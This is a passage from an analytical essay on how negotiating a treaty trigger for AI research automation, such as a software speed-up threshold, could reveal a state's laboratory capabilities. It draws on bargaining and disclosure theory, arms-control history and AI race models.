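The article's main example is China's entry into the Korean War. In the autumn of 1950, American officials were deciding whether to advance into North Korea and saw few signs that China was preparing to fight. China even suggested that South Korean troops could cross the 38th parallel if American troops stayed south of it. In late November, the American command estimated that at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" were in the North. China actually had more than 300,000 troops there, and their counterattack shattered the American-led offensive. Slantchev acknowledges that this account leaves out much of domestic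 politics, and that by November it may have been too late to avoid a war.

In talks about AI research automation, the equivalent of arming might be for A to spend much more on its own laboratories. If B is ahead and expects the talks to fail, it may want to look weak to prevent that. Accepting a low threshold would be a risky way to do so, for the reasons in the worked example. It would be safer for B to refuse and complain, as a state in second place would, that the treaty would freeze the gap. A therefore can't infer that B is behind from its complaints or its failure to show off its laboratories, although B may really be behind.

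The deception can also make A harder for B to understand. If B has persuaded A that A has little to fear, A may bargain more firmly, and B can't then treat that firmness as evidence that A's laboratories are strong.

Slantchev suggests that democracies may be worse at feigning weakness, because public debate shows how willing their leaders are to fight. That would put the United States at a disadvantage against China, though the argument may not apply to hiding how fast a state's AI laboratories are progressing.

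### When silence gives the answer away

B could refuse to discuss its laboratories at all. Whether this hides anything depends on what A thinks B could have shown it.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller whose boxes can hold up to 100 apples. The seller can leave a box unlabelled or label it vaguely, but can't lie, because buyers can count the apples later. If a box is labelled "at least six", buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. If a box has no label, they conclude that it is empty. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can withhold facts but not misstate them. The buyer responds with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", so the salesman does best to reveal everything.

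Suppose states can't fake a test of research speed, and each wants to look as slow as possible. Four states have speeds of 2, 4, 6 and 8. If all four stay silent, A guesses 5 for each, so the states at 2 and 4 do better by showing their results. The remaining two average 7, so the state at 6 shows its result too. Only the state at 8 is still silent, and A can work out its speed without seeing its result. Economists call this process unravelling.

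To interpret B's silence, A needs to know which way B would like to mislead it. If some states want to look slow and others want to look fast, either kind could stay silent. Milgrom's argument also assumes that the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding information.

Jiang (2025) explains in *Module 4*, a set of Duke University slides on company disclosure, that the cost of disclosure can also stop the unravelling. Suppose boxes are equally likely to hold any number of apples up to 100, and labelling a box costs 10 apples. Sellers with fewer than 20 apples then won't label their boxes. Those boxes hold 10 apples on average, which is what a seller with 20 would have left after paying for the label. Similarly, a state might choose not to prove its research speed if the proof would show a rival how its laboratories work.

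An even more important exception for governments comes from *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985), which asks why managers withhold information even when releasing it wouldn't damage the business. One answer, as Jiang explains, is that investors can't be sure the manager has any news, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one who has none.

Suppose that 25 of 100 apple sellers don't know how many apples are in their boxes, so they say nothing. Jiang's formula implies that the 25 informed sellers with the fewest apples, a third of the informed group, also say nothing. The uninformed sellers' boxes hold 50 apples on average and the silent informed sellers' boxes hold about 17, so buyers value an unlabelled box at about 33 apples instead of none. A seller who knows that the box holds fewer than 33 therefore gains by staying silent.

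The same arithmetic applies to B's ministry. Suppose again that A thinks B's factor is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 11, and that B wants to look slow and could prove the figure if it knew it. If A is certain that the ministry knows, A will take silence to mean 11. If there is a one in four chance that the ministry doesn't know, A will estimate about 7.7 when B is silent, so a ministry that knows of a higher figure can look slower by saying nothing. If the chance is one in two, the estimate falls to about 6.9, not far above the 6 that A would have guessed before the talks.

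This theory is about company managers, and A can only guess how much B's ministry knows. But it seems to fit governments with little access to what their companies do internally well, because an official who declines to give a speed-up factor may not have one.

If B required its laboratories to report their speed-up factors confidentially, A would have less reason to think B's ministry didn't know them, and B's silence would reveal more. Jiang describes a similar effect in companies, which are more likely to disclose bad news close to an earnings announcement, when managers probably have the figures. The talks may also prompt the ministry to ask for data, so "we don't know" is more believable in the first month of negotiations than in the twelfth.

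A leak could also expose B's silence as deliberate. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Kwon, 1988) considers investors who learn bad news from another source. If managers then reveal that things aren't as bad as investors fear, investors can tell that the managers had been withholding information. Similarly, if a newspaper reports that B's laboratories are at 10 and B proves the next day that they are at 8, A can infer that B probably had the figure all along.

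### Bluffing over many rounds

Delegations would probably meet many times, so B must also consider how a bluff will affect later meetings. Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns studied this kind of problem for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency between 1965 and 1968. In their model, players who don't fully know the game they are in learn what they can from each other's actions. Gilpin and Sandholm (2008) explain in *Solving two-person zero-sum repeated games of incomplete information* that a player with private information can use it for a gain now or conceal it to keep an advantage for later. B might therefore accept a reporting duty it dislikes this year if objecting would show A which threshold to press for next year.

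The chance of discovery makes bluffing less attractive. In the example where B proposes 3 but wants 6, suppose that B would lose 10 units in later talks if it were exposed as a bluffer. Suppose also that, if A refuses the 3, it has a 40% chance of discovering the bluff at the end of the year. B's expected gain from a refusal then falls from 6 units to 2. Its loss from an acceptance rises from 16.5 to 26.5, because A is sure to find out when the duties begin. Bluffing is now worthwhile only if the chance that A accepts is below about 7%, down from 27%.

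But A may find it hard to prove that B bluffed, because AI progress can change a state's position quickly. Suppose B proposes a threshold of 3, and a year later A learns that B's laboratories are at 5. A can't easily tell whether B was bluffing or its laboratories have sped up since. A would have better grounds for suspicion if B's laboratories reached the threshold three months after B proposed it.

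If B has a reputation for bluffing, A will learn less from any number B proposes, which gives B some protection. But A also won't believe B when it would help B to say, truthfully, that its laboratories are far from a threshold. A policy of never discussing the laboratories has a similar drawback, because B has to stay silent even when the truth would reassure A. If B makes an exception for good news, A will suspect that the laboratories are close to a threshold the next time B declines to comment.

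## What does a state lose or gain when a rival learns its position?

Hiding its position takes effort and carries risks, so B should do it only if A's knowing the position would harm B. That depends on whether B's laboratories are ahead of A's or behind them, how wide the gap is, and what A could do about it. In some cases B would be better off if A knew.

### When the secret is a lead

The most obvious danger of revealing a lead is that the rival speeds up. In the mid-1950s the United States knew that the Soviet Union had a satellite programme but underestimated its progress, and President Eisenhower gave the American programme low priority. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, Eisenhower changed course, and the US launched its own satellite four months later. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) contrasts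 this with South Africa, which hid its nuclear weapons programme. South Africa assembled its first weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990 without starting a race, although it lost imports of nuclear fuel because of American suspicions.

AI companies also react to news of others' progress. OpenAI reported starting a push on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours that somebody else had made a breakthrough. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) cites this episode and models a related case, in which a laboratory has proof that its AI is dangerous and must decide whether to warn the public. A warning helps people protect themselves, but it also gives a competitor reason to think it is falling behind, because dangerous findings are more common in advanced laboratories.

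Laboratories with the most valuable leads lose the most when a competitor chases them, so they warn less often. Suppose 60 of 100 laboratories with such proof are advanced, and a competitor gains from speeding up only if the laboratory it is chasing has at least a 50% chance of being advanced. If advanced laboratories warn two thirds as often as the others, each group sends half of the warnings, and the competitor has no clear reason to speed up or hold back. In Ding's model, the competitor therefore speeds up after some warnings and not others.

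If the lead is too big to close, learning about it discourages the competitor instead. By this logic, exposure would hurt B most when A could still catch up.

A state may be more alarmed to learn a rival's speed-up factor than to learn that the rival has a good model, because the factor also indicates how fast the rival's laboratories are likely to progress. If B's research runs at four times the old pace and A's at twice that pace, B gains on A each year by as much progress as used to take two years. A would also know that B's secrets were worth stealing. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that spying saved the Soviet atomic bomb programme a year or two.

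A could also attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that if one state seemed about to gain a decisive advantage from AI, its rivals would sabotage its projects or even destroy its data centres. States that expect this would hold back from seeking such an advantage. The three call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

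This kind of deterrence works only if rivals can see each other's progress. If B knows that A is watching, B may stop short of the threshold, but if B has already crossed it, exposure gives A a reason to strike. A might also strike by mistake. In the first example of a refusal, 40% of the states that refused weren't near the threshold.

Researchers disagree about how likely such an attack is. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, puts the risk at the high end. It applies the two causes of war that Fearon identified, private information and the difficulty of making binding promises, and gives more weight to the second. Openness doesn't solve that problem, because A could know B's exact speed-up factor and still fear what B would do with the power it was about to gain.

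*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) looks for ways the United States could calm that fear. A rival might doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, that the US is on course for one, or that the US would use it to threaten other countries' survival. If A gives each of these claims a 50% probability when applied to B, and treats them as independent, it sees a 12.5% chance of disaster. Learning that B is ahead might raise A's estimate for the second claim to 90% and the chance of disaster to 22.5%. If B could then persuade A to halve its estimate for the third claim, the chance of disaster would fall to about 11%.

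Persuading A would be hard. B could make public promises that would damage its reputation if it broke them, or set up safeguards that made an attack on other countries very difficult. But an aggressive state could make the same promises and break them once it was powerful enough not to care about its reputation. A peaceful government can also lose office. B also can't count on A to treat a company's lead as a private matter. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts saw the success of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, as a sign of American state power.

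### When the secret is a lag

A state may get a worse deal once its rival learns that it is behind. *Rationalist explanations for war* has an example in which two states, A and B, must divide $100, and fighting over it would cost each of them $20. Suppose also that B has either a 50% or a 70% chance of winning, so fighting is worth either $30 or $50 to B. If A thinks the two equally likely, it does best to offer $50, which B will accept either way. If A learns that B's chance is only 50%, it will offer $30.

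If talks about a trigger fail, the states will probably race harder rather than go to war. But a state could still lose bargaining power if its rival learns that it is slow, because it would have little to threaten the rival with.

A state might lose the chance of a deal when a rival learns its position. *The IAEA Solution*, by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, considers pacts in which the leader shares some discoveries and the other side gives up one dangerous line of research. When the rewards for coming first are high, such a pact can avert a race only if the gap between the two sides is neither too large nor too small. A leader that discovers its rival is far behind has little reason to share discoveries in exchange for the rival's restraint.

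On the other hand, a rival that fears it is behind can be more dangerous than one that feels secure. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to look into the atomic bomb, later said he would have done nothing to support it had he known that the Germans would fail to build one.

The Soviet Union hurt itself in the late 1950s by hiding its lag in missiles. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that its factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping the US would give way. The US Air Force believed the Soviets were far ahead and would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The US responded by building its own, and when it discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that the Soviets might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly sharing how many missiles they had.

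That conclusion is only partly convincing, because a rival that learns it is ahead may lose its reason to panic but keep building anyway. The US knew in 1961 that it was ahead of the Soviet Union, and by 1965 it had built more than 1,000 missiles.

### Does knowledge make a race more dangerous?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the best-known answer. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, everyone suffers a disaster.

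A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How it values a rival's success depends on what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At an enmity of 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and at 0.5, it considers a rival's success half as good as its own.

Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| | Neither team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
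|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, maximum capability 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| Enmity 0.5, maximum capability 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the first row, sharing information doubles the danger. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak, so a reckless team wins only if both are weak. When both capabilities are public, two strong teams also cut corners if they are close in capability. In the second row, losing matters less to the teams, so a smaller gap is enough for the leader to take full precautions, and knowing about the gap makes the race safer. The paper's abstract says without qualification that more information means more danger, but that is true only in the first row.

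In this model, the state with the higher score always wins, which is a strong assumption about research. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax it by adding luck and varying "decisiveness", which is how much a small advantage improves a state's chance of winning. If the race is very decisive and enmity is high, they agree with Armstrong and colleagues that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge. If the race is less decisive, public knowledge is safer, because cutting corners improves a state's chance of winning only slightly and states that can see a wide gap compete less.

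In one simulation by Emery-Xu and colleagues, the effect of a rival learning a state's position changes at the point where giving up a tenth of its precautions against an equal rival raises the state's chance of winning from 50% to about 65%. Nobody has measured this increase for AI research. The researchers expect it to grow as the remaining steps in a race become clearer, as they did with the atomic bomb. In 1939–40, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from a pound to 44 tons, but by 1942 the US could forecast fairly well how long the work would take. If AI research follows the same course, exposure would become more dangerous as laboratories approach the threshold, which is also when a trigger matters most.

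In both models, states take the fewest risks when they know nothing about anyone's position, including their own. Negotiators can do little with this result, because laboratories can't forget what they already know. Both models also assume that everyone gets the same information at once, whereas in talks one state might learn a rival's position and reveal nothing about its own. Neither model allows the states to make a deal, and Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy can get in the way of the trust a deal would need.

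In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model a race between two firms. Each chooses how fast to advance while safety research moves at its own slower pace, and disaster becomes possible once the leading firm gets ahead of that research. If the risk is moderate, each firm can keep to the safe pace because it knows that if it cheats, the other will start racing. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the US and China.

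The threat weakens if each side sees the other's progress late, for example because companies keep their newest models in-house. Suppose safety research moves at half the firms' top speed and the delay is a year. A side that cheats can then gain a lead equal to six months of full-speed work before its rival notices. If the delay is long enough, cheating is worthwhile and the restraint collapses. A state that wants its rival to hold back therefore has some reason to let the rival see into its laboratories.

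But a little more openness can make matters worse. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, models firms that each decide when to stop for good, without being sure that their rival is rational enough to stop too. If the firms trust each other only moderately, faster detection can tempt each to wait until it sees the other stop. Stopping first becomes safe again only when detection is faster still.

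### When it pays to be known

The $100 example also shows how secrecy can lead to a needless fight. Suppose now that A is 80% sure that B is the weaker kind. A does better to offer $30, because it would end up with $58 on average, more than the $50 it would keep by making the safe offer. But if B is strong, it refuses and they fight. If A had known B was strong, it would have offered $50 and avoided the fight.

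B would end up with $50 in either case, so A gets the whole benefit of openness because it makes a single offer that B can only take or leave. If B could bargain for a share of what the two save by not fighting, it would have a reason to show its strength.

In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long (2020) studied how states decide whether to reveal secret weapons in peacetime. Revealing a weapon can bring political gains but may make it less useful in a war. They found that states are more likely to reveal a capability if it can potentially be duplicated and the adversary may be unable to counter it.

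A lead in AI research automation doesn't fit that description well. A could respond to news of it by spending more, stealing B's methods or sabotaging B's data centres, and any rich state could do at least the first. If B's lead rests on one technique that A could copy, B should keep quiet. B can be more open if it has several separate advantages, or far more computing power than A could buy in time.

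B may be able to show A that its laboratories run at 4 without describing their methods. A navy can do something similar, as Holmes (2020) points out in *Article Review 145*, by letting others know that its missiles hit ships hundreds of miles away while hiding how they do it. Capability and method are harder to separate in research, though, because knowing that 4 is possible would itself help A's researchers decide what to try.

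### Is there anything left to hide?

A sceptic might say this worry is pointless because A already knows B's position. A's analysts can read published test results and the disclosures that companies must make by law. They can also run open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and A has spies. If these sources had already made A 90% sure that B was near the threshold, the refusal that raised A's estimate from 30% to 60% in the first example would raise it only to 97%.

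The objection is a good one for released models, because A can measure what B's public models do about as well as B can. But the research happens on models that nobody outside has tested, and the public gap can be a poor guide to the private one. Finke gives a gap of seven months between American and Chinese public models. If American companies kept their models in-house for six months before release and Chinese companies for two, the real gap would be 11 months. If the Chinese companies waited six months and the American companies two, it would be three months.

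Holmes recalls a naval version of this mistake. Soviet warships carried their missiles, guns and antennae on deck, while American ships stored missiles inside the hull. The Soviet ships looked more formidable but were inferior.

Disclosure laws can require companies to publish their safety policies and report accidents without revealing to outsiders how much faster the companies' research has become.

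Statements from the laboratories are even harder to use. If a Chinese laboratory announced that it had begun recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that do the same in turn, it might mean fully automated research or a model that tidies up its successor's training code. It might also be trying to impress investors or the officials who allocate computing power. A could not rely on the announcement unless it came with evidence.

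Spying is the most serious part of the objection, because a good source inside a laboratory could copy the internal figures. Governments without such a source can badly misjudge a rival, as the US did over Soviet missiles. Even if A has one, it may doubt that the source is reliable or that the figures are current. If B then refuses a threshold of 3, A has a second, independent reason to believe its spy's report, so the talks could harm B even when they tell A nothing new.

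A rival with only public sources probably could not learn the current speed-up factor inside the laboratories, how quickly it is rising, how long companies hold back their best models, or the methods behind all this. Talks about a threshold are most likely to expose the factor and its trend, since B must consider both when choosing a number. The methods are safer unless the delegates start arguing about how to measure the work.

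B's government also keeps secret the lowest threshold it would accept. Even if A had every figure from B's laboratories, it would still learn something about that threshold from B's answer to an offer of 3.

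## Why does a more precise definition give more away?

A threshold of 3 can't bind anyone until the delegations agree on what it measures, which period they compare against and who does the calculation. Each of these choices lets B ask for wording that suits its laboratories, and lets A wonder why it suits them. A complete clause might look like this:

> The duties begin when AI has raised a laboratory's rate of software progress to 3 times its average for 2020–23. All work on algorithms, training data and training runs counts, except code that AI writes and a person reviews. An outside auditor calculates the rate every quarter from the laboratory's computing records.

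The 3 and the baseline come from Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, and the rest is invented. The paper also recommended that laboratories without protective measures pause earlier, once AI has doubled the pace. B could try to change the metric, the value, the baseline period, which work counts, the exemptions or the measurement procedure.

### What each part could disclose

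The **metric** is software progress. B might prefer to measure research labour (how much faster staff get through their work) or overall AI progress. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* estimates that tripling research labour speeds up overall AI progress by a factor of only about 1.6. The estimate assumes that software accounts for two fifths of progress and that shortages of computing power absorb a quarter of the gain. If they absorbed half, the factor would be 1.4. A state short of chips therefore shows a smaller speed-up in overall progress than in labour. If B insists on measuring overall progress, A may suspect that B's researchers have sped up a lot but are waiting for chips.

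A limit on pretraining loss would suit a different kind of laboratory, one that makes most of its gains through reinforcement learning. This is the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss doesn't depend on this stage. A state with such a laboratory could therefore accept a tight limit on loss and continue much as before.

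A can learn something from how precise B's proposed **value** is. A minister could have chosen 3 or 5 arbitrarily, but if A proposes 3 and B answers with 3.4, B may have calculated that figure from real data (or taken the midpoint between two earlier offers).

B's preferred **baseline period** could reveal when its research sped up. Some accelerations are public. For example, Epoch AI, a research institute, found that the best score on its index of general AI capabilities rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Others may be known only inside a laboratory. Suppose AI agents doubled the pace of research at B's best laboratory in the spring of 2025. B would want the baseline to start after that, which would halve its factor. If B rejects a baseline that starts in January 2025 and asks for one that starts in July, A can guess that B's research sped up between those dates.

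For the **scope**, Dean and Larsen (2026) offer a starting list in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. It includes experiments on algorithms and data, generating and filtering data, training more capable models, and any use of AI inside the company that supports these. They treat customer use that feeds back into training as a separate category. If B wants to exclude that category, its models may well be learning from customers' conversations. Epoch AI goes into more detail, dividing AI research and development into over sixty tasks and rating how far current AI automates each one. If a treaty used such a list and B asked to remove four tasks, A would know where to look for B's most automated work.

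An exemption can be even more revealing, because at least one state must want it. If B proposed the exemption in the clause above, its laboratories probably use AI to write much of their code and still have people check it. If B later asked to change "reviews" to "approves", A might infer that nobody has time to read the code any more.

The age of a model could also be grounds for an exemption. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests letting companies use a model for AI research only after some time, perhaps nine months, has passed since it finished training. A state that asks for six months instead may be relying on newer models. A would learn less if B took its exemptions from a published proposal. For example, *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) would exempt narrow safety work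 and narrow product development.

B has to think about its own records to negotiate the **measurement procedure**. Dean and Larsen want companies to log who owns each computing job, which code and data it uses, and which AI agent, if any, started it. If B objects only to the entry about agents, agents probably start enough of its jobs for that entry to matter. The auditor also has to convert hours on different chips into a common unit, and a state that haggles over the rate for one chip presumably owns a lot of them.

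METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, favoured a continuous, evenly spaced metric over a single threshold, partly because it could show how close laboratories were to needing safeguards (METR, 2024). A negotiator might oppose such a metric for the same reason.

How much B cares about the wording is also evidence of how soon it expects to reach the threshold. The blog Planned Obsolescence argues that a precise definition matters more the closer a milestone seems, because for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, a change of definition can easily double or triple the forecast time. A state that expects to reach the threshold next spring therefore has much more reason to spend a week on what "reviews" means than one that expects to reach it in twenty years, although some delegations argue over wording only because their lawyers are fussy.

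### How much a single choice can convey

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If B chooses one of *n* options, its choice can carry at most log₂(*n*) bits, which is the number of times A would have to halve the list to reach one option. A choice among 4 bands can therefore carry up to 2 bits, and a choice among 16 can carry up to 4. If A thinks B's speed-up factor is between 1 and 9, a truthful choice among 4 equal bands narrows it to a range 2 points wide. With 16 equal bands, the range is half a point wide.

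Most choices reveal much less information than the limit allows. In the first example of a refusal, B's yes or no could have revealed 1 bit. On average, it gave A only about 0.16 bits of information about whether B was near the threshold, because states near the threshold sometimes gave the same answer as states that were not.

The limits add up across the parts of a clause. If the delegations can choose from 4 metrics, 16 values, 4 baselines, 8 scopes, 8 sets of exemptions and 4 procedures, they could write 65,536 different clauses. B's preferred clause could then carry up to 16 bits, only 4 of them from the value. A longer list of options raises the limit quickly. There are 487,635 ways to strike four tasks from a list of sixty, so a request to strike four could carry nearly 19 bits. Delegates who draft in their own words have even more options, and they make another choice with each new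 draft.

The limit measures how many possibilities A could rule out, not how much damage A could do with the answer. With four bits, A might learn which of 16 weeks B would like the treaty to take effect, which is of no use. But A might also learn from a single bit whether B has let AI agents run experiments unsupervised, and that would be enough for A to act if it had planned to sabotage B's laboratories once that happened.

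### The minimum that deters and the maximum that is safe

Information that a state needs to check an agreement can also help it gain an advantage over its rival. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the transparency–security trade-off and consider it the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, B could secretly arm and A could monitor it. Each round goes as follows:

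1. A either takes costly action against B, such as attacking or building up its own arms, or offers B a share of whatever they are disputing.
2. B decides whether to let A monitor it, then accepts or rejects the offer. If B rejects it, the two sides end up in conflict.
3. If B accepts, it decides in secret whether to pay for a weapons programme, which has a small chance of succeeding in that round.
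4. A may detect the programme, and is more likely to if B has opened up. If the programme succeeds, A finds out at once and has to offer B more from then on.

Without a deal, B arms, and A may respond by using force or arming itself. Under a deal, B refrains from arming and A gives it better terms, which A withdraws if it catches B cheating.

Suppose the programme costs B 1 unit, has a 10% chance of succeeding, and would leave B 30 units better off than having no deal. Cheating then gains B 2 units on average. If the most A can offer for good behaviour is worth 4 units, B will comply only if cheating brings at least a 50% chance of losing them. B loses them 10% of the time anyway, when the programme succeeds and the deal ends. A must therefore detect at least 44% of the programmes that haven't succeeded. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the general condition is

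[*p* + *d*(1 − *p*)] × *S* ≥ *pG* − *k*,

where *p* is the chance that the programme succeeds, *d* the chance that A detects it, *S* the reward for complying, *G* the gain from success and *k* the cost.

Monitoring also has an upper limit, because it helps A in a conflict, for example by showing it where to strike. Suppose the deal has 100 units to divide, and B could get 40 by throwing the inspectors out and arming openly. That leaves at most 60 for A. If conflict is worth 50 units to A without monitoring, and each 10 percentage points of detection add 2.5 units, A does better to attack once detection passes 40%. A needs at least 44% to trust B, but B isn't safe above 40%, so they can't make a deal. If better-designed inspections added only 2 units for every 10 points, B would be safe up to 50%, and any level from 44% to 50% would work.

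Coe and Vaynman also conclude that if monitoring gave A no advantage in a conflict, the two sides could always make a deal, no matter how quickly B could arm or how much it would gain by arming. They could increase monitoring until B had nothing to gain from cheating.

### Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but the United States invaded in 2003 largely to end them. A deal with inspections would have suited both sides better than war. But to be sure that the programmes had stopped, inspectors had to see Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security office that had hidden the programmes, which also protected him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Iraq obstructed inspections of the palaces and the security office in particular,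 and senior American officials took that as evidence that it had weapons. They didn't consider how likely an Iraq without weapons was to obstruct the same inspections, and A could make the same mistake if B refuses 3.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build and couldn't be hidden, so spies and newspapers could check compliance with the naval treaties without inspectors. Limits on aircraft were harder to check because a factory could switch quickly from civilian to military planes. Inspections had worked in Germany after the First World War, but Britain didn't want them at home. Its navy minister worried that they would reveal the "bareness of the cupboard" and that France would then stop believing Britain could defend it against Germany. The United States feared that Japan would learn too much about American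 defences in the Philippines.

During the Cold War, talks on freezing nuclear forces failed in 1964, but similar talks later succeeded because satellites had become good enough to count missile silos without inspections. Satellites couldn't track the mobile missiles covered by the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then concluded that it couldn't accept such inspections itself. More limited access worked, including a sensor at one factory that detected whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing how the permitted missiles worked. The Soviet leadership had also decided that its generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

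The cases support the theory, but they can't show how often the trade-off decides the outcome. Coe and Vaynman chose three cases, and much of their evidence concerns what officials believed. They note that these arms races account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the racing the trade-off caused.

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ran a broader test on 24 military technologies, asking how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use and how widely armies and businesses use each technology. If the two uses are hard to tell apart and the technology is widely used, inspectors have to see a great deal and will learn secrets unrelated to the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone", and states failed to agree on limits for almost every technology in it, including drones and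 cyber weapons.

AI research automation may fall in the dead zone. An agent that designs the next model can run on the same chips as one that answers customers' emails, and the records that would tell them apart may also contain the laboratory's best ideas.

### Leaks before anyone has signed

In Coe and Vaynman's model, A learns nothing extra until B gives it access. B gets better terms in return and can end the access later. But when B reveals information in a draft, there is no deal yet, and B can't take the information back even if the talks collapse.

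Coe and Vaynman didn't model this situation, but their framework suggests what would happen. In the deal with 100 units to divide and the better-designed inspections, any level of detection from 44% to 50% would work. Suppose A learns from one of B's proposed exemptions how B's laboratories operate, which makes conflict worth 3 units more to A and 3 less to B. A would demand more and B would settle for less, so they could still make a deal, but on worse terms for B.

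But suppose A gains 3 units from the leak and B loses only 1. Together the two sides now want 2 units more than before, and the highest safe level of detection falls from 50% to 40%. That is less than the 44% A needs, so the leak prevents a deal that both sides wanted. This could happen if the information reduced the effort needed to fight a conflict, for example by letting A destroy one data centre instead of ten.

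Inspection safeguards come too late to prevent these leaks. The sensor in the 1987 treaty protected missile designs during inspections at the factory gate, but the delegates first had to agree on what it should detect.

Drafts are weaker evidence than inspections, though, because an inspector can see what B's laboratories are doing, while a draft shows only what B would like A to agree to. B may have included an exemption to mislead A or to trade it away later.

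### What vagueness costs

B could avoid much of this by proposing that the duties begin when AI does "most of the research", since it would then have no number, baseline or exemptions to explain. But it would be hard to decide whether AI had reached that point.

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to Fortune (2026). If an agent's workday counts the same as a person's, AI was already doing 76% of the work, and A could demand that the duties begin. But OpenAI described its system as an "automated research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, and was aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028. If the clause specifies only "most of the research", either date is defensible.

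Argument also causes delay, which matters more when research is moving fast. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticises a company threshold that takes effect after a fivefold acceleration has lasted "several months", an undefined period. At five times the old pace, a laboratory makes 15 months' worth of progress in three months and 45 months' worth in nine. Two governments could disagree in good faith about whether "several" means three or nine while the laboratory makes another two and a half years' worth of progress.

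Loose wording also makes evasion easier. Westover and Sheffield want a definition that still works when companies relabel their activities to escape it. The simplest such definition counts everything an AI company does. It also leaves B no exemptions to ask for, so a precise clause need not reveal B's capabilities. But it would restrict safety research too.

But companies can also get around an exact clause. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated that among openly available reasoning models, capability at a fixed pretraining loss rose about 52% as fast as at the frontier. If that held for the leading laboratories, a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. A precise limit also helps little if nobody can measure it objectively. Lifland and colleagues discuss a limit of 1% existential risk per month, but warn that a malicious or incompetent government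 could abuse such a rule because risk assessment is subjective.

A vague definition may only postpone disclosure. To find out whether AI does "most of the research", A could reasonably ask to see nearly everything B's laboratories do. With an exact clause, an auditor might need to report only whether the factor had reached 3. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, a good definition can reduce how much A has to see, even though B reveals more by writing it.

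A banded clause is a compromise in which the delegations agree on a few ranges for the speed-up factor, such as below 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 8 and above 8, and choose the range in which the duties begin.

| | Vague clause | Banded clause | Exact clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | "AI does most of the research" | The factor enters the 4-to-8 band | The factor reaches 3.4 |
| Most the choice of value can convey | Nothing, as there is no value | 2 bits with 4 bands | 4 bits with 16 possible values |
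| What the other parts can disclose | Little during drafting, perhaps a lot in a dispute | How the laboratories work | How the laboratories work |
| Disputed activation | Very likely | Likely only near a boundary | Likely only near 3.4 |
| Evasion | Easy, by relabelling work | Depends on the metric and scope | Depends on the metric and scope |
| Late response | Likely, while the sides argue | Possible, if the best value falls between boundaries | Least likely, if the metric is good |

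Bands seem the best of the three options for setting the value. They halve what B's choice could convey, but states that would ideally start the duties at 3 have to start them at 2 or 4. The rest of the clause also has to stay as precise as before. An auditor still needs an exact metric, baseline and scope to tell 3.9 from 4.1, and B could reveal as much about its laboratories' methods in negotiating those terms as it would under an exact clause.

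Two states could also do without a threshold. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) distinguishes conditional limits from unconditional ones, such as a cap that always holds AI research and development to 10% of a company's computing power. Under that cap, B wouldn't have to choose a speed-up factor at which its duties began. It would still have to argue about which work counts as research, and it would have to accept the restrictions from the first day.

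## Did arms negotiators expose secret programmes when they argued over definitions?

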